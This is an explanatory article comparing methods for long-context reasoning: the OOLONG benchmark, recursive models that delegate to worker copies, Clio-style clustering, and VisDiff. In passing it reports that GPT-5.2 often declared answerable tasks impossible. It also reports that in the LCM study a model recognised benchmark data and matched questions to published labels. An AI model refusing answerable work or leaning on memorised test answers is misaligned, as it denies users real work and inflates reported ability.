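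The benchmark's other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and the questions are about totals and comparisons. This half is harder to split into chunks, because players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it later or decide that it never happened.

The table shows scores out of 100 for models that read the whole input at once. The first three models date from around the benchmark's launch, and Gemini 3 Pro came later.

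| Model | Synthetic, 8,000 tokens | Synthetic, 32,000 | Synthetic, 128,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 54.1 |

Misclassification explains little of the decline. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct category for every text, the four models they tested improved by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Some models left many questions unanswered. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its reasoning allowance on 64 per cent of the synthetic questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 per cent of them, and its responses often stated that the task was impossible, so it scored below the older GPT-5.

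Bertsch and colleagues point out that a program could solve the synthetic half by having a model classify each text separately and then counting the results. They defend the test by arguing that ordinary users upload a large file and ask a question without dividing up the work.

Systems that do divide up the collection score much higher. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) had a parent model write a script that starts many copies, each with its own tools and a small share of the records. On 199 synthetic questions of all lengths, GPT-5 scored 81.4 this way, compared with 59.2 for a single reading and 71.8 for a single coding agent that searched the file with text patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.8, which appears to be the highest published score for this half. These averages include many short inputs. At 4 million tokens, GPT-5 scored 66.7 and Claude Sonnet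 4.5 scored 76.7, on about 15 questions. GPT-5 also did worse on questions with a numerical answer (69.3) than on those asking for a category or a user (about 87).

A model that writes its own script may write a bad one or fail to write one at all. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) therefore moves the loop into fixed software. The model writes one instruction, and the software applies it to every record, checks the format of each answer and retries the failures. On one part of the benchmark, this system averaged 74.8, against 70.3 for Claude Code, a coding agent that used the same models but had to organise the work itself. Ehrlich and Blackman were testing their own company's product, and they had to discard some answers because the model had recognised the data. In one case it reported matching all 3,182 questions in its input to the published labels.

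On the transcripts, Gemini 3 Pro's single reading still has the best score of any discussed here.

### A model that calls itself

A recursive language model is a general way of letting a model decide how to divide its input. The procedure of Zhang and colleagues has five steps:

1. A program stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session, without showing it to the model.
2. The program tells the main model how long the input is, shows it a short piece of the beginning and explains how to get at the rest.
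3. The main model writes code. This code can search the text, cut it up and, inside a loop, send each piece to another copy of the model with a question.
4. The session runs the code and keeps the results in variables. The main model gets back only the beginning of whatever the code printed.
5. The main model writes more code in the light of this, and continues until it has put an answer in a variable called "Final".

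The main model coordinates the workers without having read the collection. It can request any part of it and change its questions after reading the replies. Because the code makes the calls, a two-line loop can send a question to thousands of workers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the workers. The table gives scores, with the average cost per question in brackets. OOLONG-Pairs is a variant that requires comparing nearly every pair of records and answering with a list. Each research question came with 1,000 documents.

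| Method | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) | Research questions (6–11 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) | input too long |
| Repeated summaries | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 70.5 ($0.57) |
| Python session, no workers | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 88.0 ($0.44) |
| Python session with workers | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 91.3 ($0.99) |

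On the research questions, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model and searching it with code. Workers mattered more on the two tasks where every record needs a judgement, since code alone can only look for keywords. The 12-point improvement on OOLONG is less certain than it looks, because it amounts to only six of the 50 questions. The result for pairs is much clearer, because a single reading failed almost completely even though the input fitted easily into the context window. Once workers have classified the records, ordinary code can compare every pair.

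The typical run cost less than a typical single reading, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. Runs could also be slow because the workers answered one after another.

Workers can also have workers of their own. Allowing up to three levels raised GPT-5's score on pairs from 58.0 to 76.0, but allowing a second level cut the open model Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its code, and each added level gave it more chances to make them.

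An independent replication was less favourable. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two other open models on 20 questions per condition. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG when it read the input itself, 60.0 with one level of workers and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 with one level, but the zero is misleading because the model had found answers and failed to give them in the required format. Both models always found a hidden number in a single reading but sometimes missed it with the recursive method. In one run, DeepSeek was asked about the "magic numbers" in the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Finding the number took DeepSeek an average of 3.6 seconds in a single reading, 89 seconds with one level and 345 with two. Wang's OOLONG inputs had at most about 65,000 tokens, so these results mainly show that splitting an input can do harm when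 the model could have handled it whole.

Training can also make models better at dividing work. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model with 27 billion parameters to act as the coordinator. It averaged 58.5 across eight difficult benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for the same model using the recursive method without this training and 30.5 for a single reading. It called on workers in 43 per cent of its runs before training and 97 per cent afterwards. Their explanation is that a worker's chunk looks much the same whether the collection is short or long, so a coordinator that has learned to divide short inputs well can divide long ones the same way.

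The model learned these divisions from training data that taught it programs for solving each benchmark. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had worked out those programs from separate examples. The trained model still scored only 39.8 on CTC-Bench, whose parts include "Outlier", "Absence" and "Contradiction". Two records that contradict each other may look normal to workers who read them separately.

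### Summarising first and grouping afterwards

All these systems start from a question. Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use its Claude models for, without choosing categories beforehand or having staff read the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works. A model reads each conversation and writes a short note on one aspect of it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out personal details. A program groups similar notes into clusters, and a model summarises each cluster. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or users, and another model checks the remaining summaries for private information. The original version also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy.

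The coordinator can therefore discover a topic that no worker identified. A worker that reads one request for help with a dream journal has no reason to report it as a trend, but a thousand similar notes will form a cluster.

Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can find patterns in what people ask about, which the notes record, but much weaker evidence that it can find patterns in anything the notes leave out.

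Privacy protection also makes rare patterns harder to find. If a pattern must appear in at least 50 conversations to be reported, a new kind of misuse that appears in only 40 is left out. Lowering the minimum would reveal more rare patterns but make it easier to identify individuals. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that even the existing safeguards could fail together and let personal details through several stages.

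### A thousand repair reports

Summaries lose information because their writers have to decide what matters before anyone knows the question. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 repair reports about a washing machine. In 200 of them the machine stopped in the middle of a wash, and the other 800 describe different faults. Cold damages a part whose failure can stop the machine, but the manufacturer doesn't know this. An unheated room comes up in 60 of the 200 reports and in 40 of the 800, usually in passing, as when a customer tells the engineer to come round to the garage.

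Twenty workers read 50 reports each and summarise every report in a sentence. "Machine stops mid-wash, door stays locked" is a good summary, and it leaves out the garage the machine is in because that seems irrelevant. In this example, when a report mentions the room, its summary does too only one time in 20.

| | Stopped mid-wash | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 800 |
| Reports that mention an unheated room | 60 | 40 |
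| Summaries that mention it | 3 | 2 |
| "Yes" answers on a second reading | 58 | 46 |

A coordinator who has only the summaries finds five mentions of a cold room, three of them among the machines that stopped. If the room had nothing to do with the fault, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. The summaries contain hundreds of other details, and many will be split just as unevenly by chance. Grouping the summaries wouldn't help either, because they would cluster by fault.

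But three mentions are enough to suggest a hypothesis. The coordinator can send the workers back to the full reports to check whether each one says that the machine stood in an unheated room. Suppose the workers notice 95 per cent of the mentions and wrongly answer "yes" for 1 per cent of the other reports. They will answer "yes" for about 58 of the 200 machines that stopped and 46 of the 800 others, or 29 per cent against 6. That difference is about seven times its standard error, so chance is no longer a serious explanation.

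The second reading succeeds because the question specifies which detail to keep. Each worker can answer with a single bit, and the coordinator only has to count the answers. No single report has to prove the pattern, since each one contains both the fault and the room, just as each piece of a table cut by rows keeps every column.

A second reading to test 20 hypotheses needn't take much more computation than the first, because the workers can answer questions about all 20 each time they read a report. One of the 20 will probably pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by luck, so the coordinator should demand stronger evidence. It is also safer to test each hypothesis only on reports that didn't suggest it.

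A second reading can test an idea only if someone has already had it. If only one summary in 100 kept the detail that a machine was in a cold room, there would be a 55 per cent chance that no summary of a stopped machine mentioned it. Asking the workers to note "anything unusual" might not help, because a garage isn't unusual.

A better way to get hypotheses is to have one model compare a sample of complete reports. With 40 reports from each group, it would see about 12 mentions of an unheated room in one group and two in the other. At 300 tokens each, the 80 reports total 24,000 tokens, which a model can read at once. The sample only has to suggest the pattern, because the workers will check it in all 1,000 reports. This works for common patterns but not for rare ones. If only five reports contained the clue, a sample of 80 would miss all of them about two-thirds of the time.

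### Proposing differences between sets of images

VisDiff, from *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), uses the same two stages to describe how one set of pictures differs from another. One model captions a sample of pictures from each set. A language model compares the two lists of captions and proposes differences, such as "more pictures taken at night". Then CLIP, a model that scores how well a description fits a picture, tests each proposal on both sets. A proposal ranks highly if it fits one set much better than the other.

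No model has to see the two sets side by side. Just a few captions that mention darkness may be enough for the language model to propose it. Because CLIP looks at the pictures rather than the captions, it can then find the night scenes whose captions mentioned only a street and some cars.

The researchers tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. On the hardest pairs, its first suggestion was right about 60 per cent of the time, and one of its first five was right about 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise, either the language model never proposed the difference or CLIP ranked it too low. The language model can't propose a detail that the captioning model never mentions, and a real difference will fail the check if CLIP can't recognise it. The researchers describe VisDiff as "far from guaranteed to uncover all meaningful differences" and say that a person should interpret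 the results.

Checking each fragment separately also misses patterns that depend on comparing fragments. Suppose ten of the repair reports came from one dishonest customer who used ten different names but the same telephone number. Each report would look ordinary, and no yes-or-no question about a single report would expose the fraud unless the question already contained that number. The workers would have to send every telephone number to the coordinator, whose program could quickly find the repeats, but someone would first have to think of asking for the numbers.
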